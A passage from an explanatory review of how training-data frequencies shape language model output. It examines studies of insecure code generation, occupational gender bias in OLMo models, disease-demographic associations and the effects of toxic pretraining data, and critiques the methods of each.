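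Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%), reproduced the developers' later fix in 39 (25.5%), and wrote something else in the other 63 (41.2%). Most matches were exact. For the rest, at least two of three independent programmers had to agree that the suggestion amounted to the flawed or the fixed version. Of the 90 suggestions that matched either version, 57% had the flaw. This split is far more even than the one for deprecated calls, perhaps because the code before the gap did little to make either version more likely.

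Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, since it avoided many of their mistakes. The comparison is unfair to the developers because the study included only cases in which a programmer had made the mistake, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. Other programmers would probably have avoided many of the same flaws. The study also did not check whether the 63 other suggestions were secure.

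Memorization may have affected these results too. Before the programmers reviewed anything, 43% of the suggestions exactly matched either the flawed or the fixed code, although GitHub had reported that Copilot copies long passages only about 1% of the time. If Copilot had trained on these projects, whether it reproduced the flaw or the fix may have depended on how many copies of each version were in the corpus. The proportion of fixes rose from 15.7% for vulnerabilities published in 2017 to 40.6% for those from 2019, while the proportion of flaws stayed between 31% and 35%. Asare and colleagues had no access to the training data and could not explain the trend.

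### Failure rates by type of flaw

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, measured how often models write insecure code when the prompt contains no code. They gave seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 500 ordinary programming requests in areas where security matters. Of the 3,500 programs, 55.8% had at least one flaw.

| Type of task | Programs with a flaw |
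|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Handling of user input | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

The most common problem was integer overflow. To store n numbers, a C program multiplies n by the size of each number and reserves that much memory. If the product is too large for the integer type, it wraps around to a smaller value. The program then reserves too little memory and may overwrite other data. A guard prevents this by first checking that n isn't too large.

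These rates depend heavily on the scoring tool, COBALT, which belongs to the company that Blain and Noiseux founded. On a subset of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 64.8%, while Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6%. COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and then uses a mathematical solver to search for an input that triggers the fault. The solver confirmed faults in 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 flawed programs. A confirmation shows that some value of n causes an overflow, but not that an attacker could supply that value, because another function in a larger program might already have limited n. The overflow test also assumed 32-bit arithmetic, in which overflow occurs at much smaller values than in 64-bit arithmetic.

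The ranking of flaws also varies between studies. Cryptography had the lowest failure rate here, but Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, found weak cryptography among the hardest problems for five open models to avoid. When a task called for unpredictable random numbers, only 47% to 55% of the models' programs were secure. Programs were also secure more often in Python (78% to 88%) than in C# (55% to 59%), although the tasks differed between languages.

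### Is unguarded C code online to blame?

Blain and Noiseux suggest that models leave out overflow guards because C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks them. Their evidence is that the problem appeared in all seven models and that asking for secure code made almost no difference in memory-allocation code. They did not count guarded and unguarded code in any corpus.

The explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce the same results. Programmers may often put the check outside the function that reserves the memory, and a model asked for a single short function would then leave it out. Post-training may also favour brief, readable answers. Even if training data is the cause, the 67% and 87% failure rates don't show how common unguarded code is, because the models ran at temperature zero.

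The Copilot study is weak evidence against a simple version of the claim. When the original flaw was an integer overflow, Copilot reproduced the fix about three times for every two times it reproduced the flaw. There were very few such cases, and Copilot was completing code in established projects rather than answering a short request. If the difference is real, it suggests that the rate depends on the kind of code the prompt resembles as well as on how common guards are across the internet.

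A better test would count guarded and unguarded allocations separately in tutorials, small scripts and mature projects, then sample from a model at temperature 1 with prompts that resemble each source. Retraining the model on code with the guards added would show whether the data is the cause.

### Asking for secure code

Blain and Noiseux repeated 50 of their requests with an added instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. Across five models, the share of flawed programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points and GPT-4o by 8, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. The researchers describe the average gain as noise.

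Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 programs with confirmed flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The researchers conclude that models have knowledge of these flaws but don't use it when writing code. But the experiment included no secure programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. The result shows that models can often flag such a flaw when asked to look for one, but it doesn't show how well they distinguish insecure code from secure code.

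More specific feedback appears to work better than a general request. Datta and colleagues ran each program through an automatic scanner, told the model which types of flaw the scanner had found, and asked for a revision. After three rounds, the average share of secure programs had risen from 70.74% to 79.43%, with the largest gain in the first round. The same scanner also graded the revisions, so part of the gain may come from changes that satisfy the scanner without making the code more secure.

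### Instruction tuning on security fixes

Ordinary instruction tuning does little to make code more secure. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* that leading instruction-tuned models produced secure code about 60% of the time, much like their base versions. As in Blain and Noiseux's study, adding security instructions to the prompt did not help significantly.

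He, Vero and colleagues built on SVEN, a method that He and Vechev introduced in 2023. SVEN continues training code-completion models on pairs of insecure and corrected programs, which He and Vechev checked by hand. When He, Vero and colleagues applied it during instruction tuning, the models became more secure but less useful in general.

Their own method, SafeCoder, collects the pairs automatically. It searches hundreds of millions of changes on GitHub for likely security fixes, then uses CodeQL, a static analysis tool, to confirm that each change removed a vulnerability. The two programs in a pair differ only in the fix. In one example, the insecure version creates a 1,024-bit RSA key and the secure version creates a 2,048-bit key.

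SafeCoder trains only on the tokens that differ. For tokens in the secure version, it uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For a token in the insecure version to which the model gives a probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p),

which is zero only when p is zero. If a model gives the 1,024-bit key a probability of 60%, this loss is 0.92, and at 10% it is 0.11. Instead of matching the frequency of short keys, SafeCoder's loss pushes their probability towards zero, however common they were in pretraining.

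The researchers mixed these pairs with 5 or 12 times as much ordinary instruction data. They also repeated rare cases until each combination of flaw and programming language had at least 20 or 40 examples. Across 60 test scenarios, six models tuned this way produced secure code about 90% of the time, and they did about as well on general benchmarks as models without the security training. The targeted data therefore had a much larger effect than the general instruction data, even though there was much less of it.

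The 90% figure needs the same caution as the results of cleaning training data with Semgrep, because CodeQL both selected the training pairs and graded the output. CodeQL detected none of the flaws, mostly integer overflows, that Blain and Noiseux's solver had confirmed in 90 programs.

Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, compared fine-tuning with three kinds of security prompt on GPT-5, o4-mini and three other models. Fine-tuning on secure examples led to about 80% fewer vulnerabilities on average than the best prompt. The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

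The type of flaw made a large difference. Every method eliminated SQL injection, in which an attacker changes a database query by typing code into an input field. The models were much worse at checking user input properly and at limiting how many requests a user can make. Jahromi and colleagues attribute this to how complex these protections are to write correctly. Both prompting and fine-tuning sometimes introduced new weaknesses, often because the input checks the model added were themselves flawed.

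## Gender and occupation in the open OLMo models

Most studies of insecure and outdated code had to guess how common a practice was in a model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for every stage of its OLMo models and a copy of the model from the end of each stage, so researchers can follow a practice from the pretraining corpus to the finished model.

Giving a worker a gender, such as calling an engineer "he", is one practice that suits this comparison, because a program can detect it as easily in a model's output as in the corpus.

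### Counting gendered words for 220 occupations

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied the first OLMo 7B, which was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words (such as "he", "father" and "she") in sentences that named the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. Women were also less represented in the corpus than in the US workforce for the same occupations.

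They then had three versions of the model write about each occupation: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and DPO. The base model completed 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Thirteen were neutral, five flattering and five unflattering. The other two versions answered 23 requests of the same three kinds. With four sampling settings and 50 responses to each combination, this produced over 3 million texts. The researchers labelled a text male or female if all its gendered words pointed to one gender, and discarded the rest.

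To summarize the results, they used a stereotype score that measures how far an occupation is from an even split. If w is the share of women, the score is

|w − 0.5|,

averaged over all occupations. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 if everyone has the same gender.

| | Average stereotype score | Equivalent split | Average change in women's share from the corpus | Correlation with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
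| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | 75–25 | – | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | 85–15 | −8.5 points | strong |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 | 71–29 | +10.5 points | moderate to low |
| After instruction tuning and DPO | 0.25 | 75–25 | +27.1 points | moderate to low |

The strong correlation means that occupations with more women in the corpus also tended to have more women in the base model's output. Frequency matching predicts this, but a model could rank the occupations correctly and still get every rate wrong.

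The stereotype score can be misleading because it ignores which gender is in the majority. The corpus and the DPO model have the same average score, but women's share is 27 points higher in the DPO model's output. In architecture and engineering, women's share rose by 51 points, from roughly 19% in the corpus to 70% in the DPO model's output. The score still fell from 0.31 to 0.20, because the new female majority is smaller than the male majority in the corpus.

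Scores for whole sectors also appear to let female-leaning and male-leaning jobs cancel out, so a low score doesn't mean that each job in the sector is balanced. The cleaning sector has only four occupations, and one of them, homemaker, is 84.8% female, or 0.348 from an even split. If the sector's score were the average distance from an even split, homemaker alone would make it at least 0.087, but the reported score is 0.02.

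### Does the base model amplify the imbalance?

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the imbalance in its training data. The model's average score is higher than the corpus's, and women's share is 8.5 points lower in its output than in the corpus. However, they counted gender differently in the corpus and in the output, and this alone could have produced much of the gap.

The corpus count included every gendered word in the relevant sentences, but the output count excluded texts with both male and female words, which exaggerates the majority gender's share. Suppose each text contains two gendered words, chosen independently, and each has a 60% chance of being male. Then 36% of texts have two male words, 16% have two female words and 48% are mixed. Excluding the mixed texts leaves 36 male texts out of every 52, so a 60–40 split becomes about 69–31. A 75–25 split becomes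 90–10.

This is an inference from the method, and Thaler and colleagues did not test it. The words in a real text are far from independent, because "he" and "his" usually refer to the same person. If every gendered word in a text referred to the worker, there would be no mixed texts and no exaggeration. In the example, women's share falls by 15 points for an occupation with a 75–25 split. The reported average fall is 8.5 points, so discarding mixed texts could explain anything from none of the gap to all of it. Applying the same rule to the corpus and the output would show how much it explains.

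The corpus counts may also make occupations look more balanced than they are. In the sentence "The doctor told her to rest", the female word refers to the patient, but it counts towards female doctors. Sentences like this pull every occupation's gender ratio towards the overall ratio of gendered words in the corpus.

Three of the four sampling settings favoured likely words, which could also add to the gap. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling setting and prompt type together explained only 2.2% of the variation in women's share for the base model. But most of that variation probably comes from the very large differences between occupations, so 2.2% could still amount to a few percentage points.

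### Matching captions to prompts in an image model

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that most of the apparent amplification of gender bias in Stable Diffusion's images disappeared once they compared the images with the right part of the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on pairs of images and captions collected from the web. The researchers had it draw people in 62 occupations and used another model to classify the people in the generated and training images as male or female.

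If G is the percentage of women among the generated images for an occupation and T is the percentage among the training images, their measure of amplification is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

For example, 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption showed women, compared with 10% of the generated images. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points from an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points. Unlike the average change in women's share that Thaler and colleagues report, this formula counts any move towards an even split as a reduction, whether women's share rises or falls. It can't handle occupations whose majority gender differs between the training and generated images, and Seshadri and colleagues left those out.

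The captions often stated the person's gender, but the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never did. People seem to mention gender more when it is unexpected. Captions included a gender word for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not state a gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts.

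| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompts in wording | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 is less impressive than it looks because many of those captions state the person's gender, and the model matched the stated gender 98% of the time. The figure of 2.05 is a better test of what the model does when the caption doesn't state a gender, although the model was trained on these exact captions and may have memorized some of the images.

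Some amplification also remained in the matched comparison, and its size varied with the prompt. It was 1.11 points for prompts using "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those using "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could even reverse the majority gender, as with attorneys, who were mostly men in portraits but mostly women in photos "at work".

The drop from 12.57 to 4.35 points is good evidence that the image model's output follows the frequency of women within a context more closely than their overall frequency. OLMo's base model may behave similarly. Writers of ordinary text probably also specify "female engineer" more often than "male engineer", and Thaler and colleagues counted such phrases even though their prompts contained no similar phrases. A fairer comparison would count how often each pronoun comes first in passages that introduce an engineer without giving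 a gender.

### More female characters after post-training

After post-training, OLMo 7B shifted in the opposite direction, towards women. It is unclear how much of this change came from the training, because the prompts changed too. The base model completed openings such as "The [occupation] is", while the two post-trained versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". The same model might produce women more often when asked for a profile than when completing a sentence.

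Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used prompts that were more similar across training stages. They studied the newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after pretraining, instruction tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Every prompt called for a short story about someone in one of 15 occupations and left the model to choose details such as name and gender. The base model received this as a description followed by the opening words of the story, and the later versions received it as an instruction.

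Another model classified the main character in each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or unstated. It was correct 90.5% of the time on a separate set of stories for which the prompt had specified the gender.

The researchers report odds, the probability that a character is female divided by the probability that the character is male. A 50% chance of being female corresponds to odds of 1, and a 75% chance to odds of 3.

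| Latest stage of training | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72–3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 times | 1.65–4.65 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14–4.62 |

The increase over the base model is clear at all three later stages, although the slightly different prompts may have contributed to it. The differences among these stages are much less certain because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. Most of the change seems to have happened during instruction tuning.

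Lower temperatures also made female characters more common, as expected where women are already the majority. Like OLMo 3, the Qwen model tested by Che and colleagues favoured female characters.

For nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, even the base model made more characters female than one would expect from the US workforce. OLMo 7B's base model, by contrast, wrote about women less often than they appear in its corpus. The two studies used different models and pretraining data, but their prompts also differ a lot. A story about an invented person's background, hopes and challenges belongs to a different genre from a sentence about what an engineer does during the day. A base model that matches frequencies within each context could easily produce more women in one genre than in the other.

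A model can write more female characters and still write about women and men differently. When the prompt specified the character's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men much more varied. For stories about women, the increase was smaller after instruction tuning and not statistically significant after the later stages.

### Gender in the instruction data

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the frequency of women in OLMo 3's instruction-tuning data, either overall or in particular occupations, cannot explain the model's shift towards female characters. They searched the roughly 2.1 million requests and answers used for instruction tuning. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, making up about 52% of the gendered words. But for most of the 15 occupations, and for most of a longer list of 284, the workers mentioned were predominantly men.

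This is evidence against a simple form of frequency matching, in which the model copies the overall share of women in each job from the instruction data. It is weaker evidence against matching within a context, such as fiction. The researchers measured the gender of workers only in the users' requests, whereas instruction tuning usually trains a model to predict the answers. Most mentions of an engineer or a doctor also have little to do with fiction. The study did not measure the share of women among characters whose gender the answer had to make up, which is the relevant figure. The answers could contain thousands of stories about female scientists without much effect on the totals.

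Preference training, which doesn't aim to match shares, needs no such imbalance in its data.

### How the level can change while the order persists

In both studies, manual jobs stayed among the most male after post-training. In OLMo 3's stories, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but 0.006 times as high for carpenters. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training increases the number of women but leaves the base model's occupational stereotypes in place.

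The two can change separately because the odds that a character with a given job is female can be the product of two factors, one specific to the job and one that applies to every story. This table uses hypothetical starting percentages to show what would happen if post-training multiplied the odds for every job by 3.14.

| Occupation | Female characters before | Female characters after |
|---|---|---|
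| Carpenter | 2% | 6% |
| Programmer | 20% | 44% |
| Doctor | 50% | 76% |
| Nurse | 90% | 97% |

The share of women rises in every job, and the jobs stay in the same order when ranked by that share. Carpenters are still nearly all men because tripling very small odds leaves them small. A training set could have this effect without teaching the model anything about particular jobs, for example if its stories tended to have female characters whatever the job.

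Gadhia and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assumes a common multiplier like this one, so its odds ratios can't test whether the order of occupations changed. The evidence on the order comes from the rates they measured for each occupation. The most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters.

No single multiplier fits the results for OLMo 7B. The table shows how many percentage points women's share was above or below its level in the corpus.

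| Sector | Base model | After instruction tuning | After instruction tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Healthcare support | −2.2 | +9.8 | +33.9 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

The odds that a person was a woman were higher in the DPO model's output than in the corpus, by a factor of about ten for engineering but only about two for construction. Women were slightly less common in engineering than in installation and repair in the corpus (roughly 19% against 23%), but more than twice as common in engineering as in installation and repair in the DPO model's output. Post-training seems to have preserved the division between manual and other work better than the ranking within each group, which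 would also explain why the correlation with the corpus weakened.

### Stereotyped sentences throughout training

Most tests of stereotypes compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences instead of counting what it writes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied two such tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, to models from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families at many points in training. One pair is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

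To connect the scores with the training text, the researchers measured how much more often two words occurred near each other than chance would predict. For a word u, such as "Italy", and a word v, such as "lazy", the measure is

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))],

where P(u, v) is the probability of finding v within 40 words of u. They calculated it for the stereotyped word and for its alternative, and subtracted one from the other. Because the formula divides by how common each word is, a word doesn't score highly just for being frequent.

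The models favoured stereotypes more when the corpus linked the words more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, appeared within about 2,000 steps, and persisted in OLMo 2 through post-training. The stereotype scores also rose early, mostly in the first 7% of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. These results support conditional frequency as an explanation, although, as with popular misconceptions, the writers of some of the counted texts may be rejecting the stereotype.

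Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. The effects were small and inconsistent. Models trained only on Dolma or only on DCLM, another web corpus, scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, but a model trained on a mixture with 75% DCLM scored 63.5%. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

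Many of these differences may be due to chance. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting conditions, scores had standard deviations of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. None of the 25 datasets was designed to make stereotypes rarer, and the researchers did not count how often stereotypes appeared in each. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of general quality filters than about the effects of removing stereotypes.

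Post-training hardly changed the overall scores, despite the large rise in female characters. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Both sentences in a StereoSet pair are about the same group, and only the description changes. A model could therefore become much more likely to write about women and keep the same score, as long as it described them the same way.

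### Diseases and demographic groups

In medicine, researchers can compare both the training data and the model's output with the true share of patients in each group. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted how often 18 diseases appeared within 50 words of terms for race or gender in RedPajama, an open corpus modelled on the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. They compared the counts with US disease statistics and with patient cases that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study.

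Only 8% of the disease mentions had a term for race nearby. Of those terms, 46% were for Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 38% were for White people, who make up 58%. The excess of terms for Black people may come partly from uses of "black" as a colour. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that writers tend to mention a patient's race only if the patient isn't White. The captions for female mechanics raise the same problem, because counting explicit labels overstates the share of groups that writers are more likely to label.

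Frequency explained some of GPT-4's choices but not others.

| Disease and group | Share in the corpus, compared with real patients | Share in GPT-4's cases, compared with real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, Black patients | slightly too high | far too high |
| Hepatitis B, Asian patients | slightly too high | far too high |
| Tuberculosis, Hispanic patients | too low | too high |

The first two rows look like amplification, but the third can't be amplification of the corpus counts, because the errors go in opposite directions. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or may connect a group with a disease through a third factor such as poverty. Context could also be responsible, because a request for a patient case probably resembles medical teaching material more than ordinary web pages, and people who write teaching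 cases may mention race mainly when they consider it a clue to the diagnosis. Counting the patients in teaching cases separately would test this.

RedPajama is also only a substitute for GPT-4's unpublished training data, and GPT-4 had been post-trained. Thaler and colleagues mention a related 2024 project, *Cross-Care*, in which Chen, Gallifant and colleagues examined disease associations in a limited pretraining corpus.

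*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* found that when models wrote artificial health records, the gender balance tracked real prevalence across 18 diseases, while the racial balance did so for only some of them. The study compared the records with real patients rather than with training text, so a match could mean either that the text reflects real prevalence or that the model learned the medical facts.

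Training on a specialized corpus does not remove these associations. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested whether changing a patient's demographic details altered how readily a model prescribed opioids. Models trained on an 89-billion-token healthcare corpus prescribed them too often for some ethnic groups, including American Indian patients, and too rarely for elderly people. Models trained on general web text showed different patterns, and model architecture also affected the results.

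## Toxic text: adding it, removing it and labelling it

Few people want a model to produce insults or threats, so there is less dispute about the right rate for abusive language than for stereotypes. Researchers have also controlled how much abusive language the training text contains in experiments. They have added it to a clean corpus, removed it from an ordinary one, and kept it but labelled it.

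Many of these studies measure abuse with the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines toxic text as text that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. The classifier's score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily more abusive than one that scores 0.6.

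Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared two models whose corpora differed in toxicity. Documents with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 made up 4.3% of the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 0.6% of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. When the models wrote without a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33% for GPT-2 and 16% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. If the 25 texts are independent, those chances correspond to about 1.6% and 0.7% per text. The C4 model's rate is close to the 0.6% in its corpus, while GPT-2's is less than half the 4.3% in its corpus. The comparison is rough because it sets whole documents against 20-token snippets, and a toxic document can contain many harmless passages.

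The prompt made more difference than the corpus. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 88% for GPT-2 and 87% for the C4 model, compared with 48% and 44% with harmless prompts. Abuse was seven times as common in GPT-2's corpus, but the two models had almost the same results when given text to continue. This fits an explanation based on how often abuse follows similar text in the corpus much better than one based on how often it appears overall. However, counting only the worst of 25 attempts can hide differences between models when both score high.

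### Mixing 4chan posts into clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, set the share of toxic text directly. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers kept the amount of clean text at about 20 billion tokens and trained two models at each share.

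They then sampled 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings chosen because they lead models to write abuse. Perspective scored the continuations, here from 0 to 100.

The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose from 0% to 20%. At 10%, the average score was 49.5 on ToxiGen and 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 41.4 and 31.2 for the model trained only on C4. The increase was far from proportional, since the C4 model had almost no toxic training text and still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen. Many of the prompts were toxic, and Perspective tends to give high scores to harmless text about minorities.

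Li and colleagues got their surprising results when they tried to make the models less toxic. One method was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal state that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the state away from toxicity as the model writes. The table also gives the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a method damages the model's general ability.

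| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% 4chan | Loss, 0% / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

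The model trained on 10% 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. But medium and strong steering also damaged it more, so comparing the two models at the same steering strength is a little unfair. After medium steering, the 10% model has about the same loss as the clean model after strong steering (2.85 against 2.88). In that comparison, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. With weak steering, it is clearly less toxic on both.

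Steering is rare in practice, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more.

| Share of 4chan posts | After instruction tuning, ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts | After DPO, ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 / 28.0 | 38.9 / 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 / 26.2 | 33.9 / 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 / 25.8 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 / 25.8 | 26.9 / 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 / 26.4 | 29.3 / 16.0 |

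The toxic data made instruction tuning only slightly better at reducing toxicity, but it made DPO much better. I find this the most convincing part of the study, because the loss after DPO barely changed with the share of 4chan posts (2.70 to 2.75), so damage to the model can't explain the lower toxicity.

The benefit stops growing once toxic text makes up 10% to 15% of the pretraining data. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues do not recommend 10% as a general rule, and the best share could well differ for larger models or longer training.

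### A clearer representation of toxicity

Li and colleagues propose that a model that has trained on more abuse represents toxicity more distinctly, which gives later training something precise to act on. Models have to represent more concepts than their internal state has dimensions, so some concepts end up with similar directions. The study defines the entanglement of concept i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j,

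where each v is a direction of length one. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for, say, religion, pushing a model away from insults also pushes it away from religion.

To test whether rarity causes entanglement, the researchers trained a tiny model, with an internal state of only four dimensions, on 12 artificial patterns. The patterns they made rare became more entangled than the rest. As they added examples of these patterns, the entanglement fell towards the average for the others. Similarly, Merullo and colleagues found that models store a factual relation in a simpler form once its examples are common enough.

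The evidence from OLMo-1B is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. The classifiers were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than for the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The model trained with 4chan posts also had more heads whose classifiers were highly accurate, which matters more for steering because steering used only 30 heads.

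This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. The study did not measure entanglement in OLMo-1B, and it compared the clean model with the 25% model, although steering worked best at 10%. A clearer representation therefore can't explain on its own why the benefit shrinks above that share. Perhaps the more toxic base models have more to correct. The posts also differ from C4 in slang, format and subject, and the experiment had no comparison model trained on posts from a politer forum to show whether the toxicity is what helps.

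Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests to the 10% model and 46% of those to the clean one. That difference could be due to chance.

### Filtering for toxicity and for quality

Before this experiment, the usual reason to keep toxic text was that models need it to recognize abuse, for instance in content moderation. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered corpora and measured how well each recognized toxic text and how much it generated. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. The table shows results for C4 relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

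| What the filter removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| The least toxic text | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| The lowest-quality text, mild filter | 90.6% | +7.3% | −0.1% |
| The lowest-quality text, strict filter | 45.6% | +9.6% | +1.8% |
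| The highest-quality text | 73.3% | +9.7% | −0.9% |

Removing toxic text made the models less toxic, and removing more of it had a larger effect. Filtering also made them worse at recognizing toxicity. Losing training data is probably not the main reason, since the strict quality filter removed even more text and improved recognition. Even the strictest toxicity filter only halved toxic output. These filters score whole documents, so they miss an abusive sentence in a mild document. Similarly, flaws that Semgrep missed remained after the Python functions were cleaned.

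Quality filtering had the opposite effect on toxic output. The quality classifier keeps text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and does not select for politeness. In the Pile, books scored high for quality but were also the most profane, toxic and sexually explicit part. In both corpora, highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than mildly toxic ones. Removing advertisements and garbled pages can therefore make fluent prose that contains insults a larger share of the remaining text. In a separate test, leaving books out of the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2%.

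This explanation is incomplete, because removing the *highest*-quality text increased toxic output by about as much. Longpre and colleagues also found little difference in toxicity between documents classified as high and low quality.

The increase in toxic output under the strict quality filter may be partly noise. The figure averages the relative changes on three tests, and most of the rise comes from one of them, which uses prompts about gender, race and religion. On that test, the unfiltered C4 model scored 3.4% in the quality comparison but 3.9% in the toxicity comparison. If the baseline were 3.9%, the average increase would be about 4% instead of 9.6%. This difference in baselines is far too small to explain the 52% fall under the strict toxicity filter. The evidence that quality filters don't remove toxicity is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reliably add it.

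### Dialects and mentions of minorities

Toxicity filters rely on classifiers, which make more mistakes on text by or about some groups than others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace these mistakes to the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments, and classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

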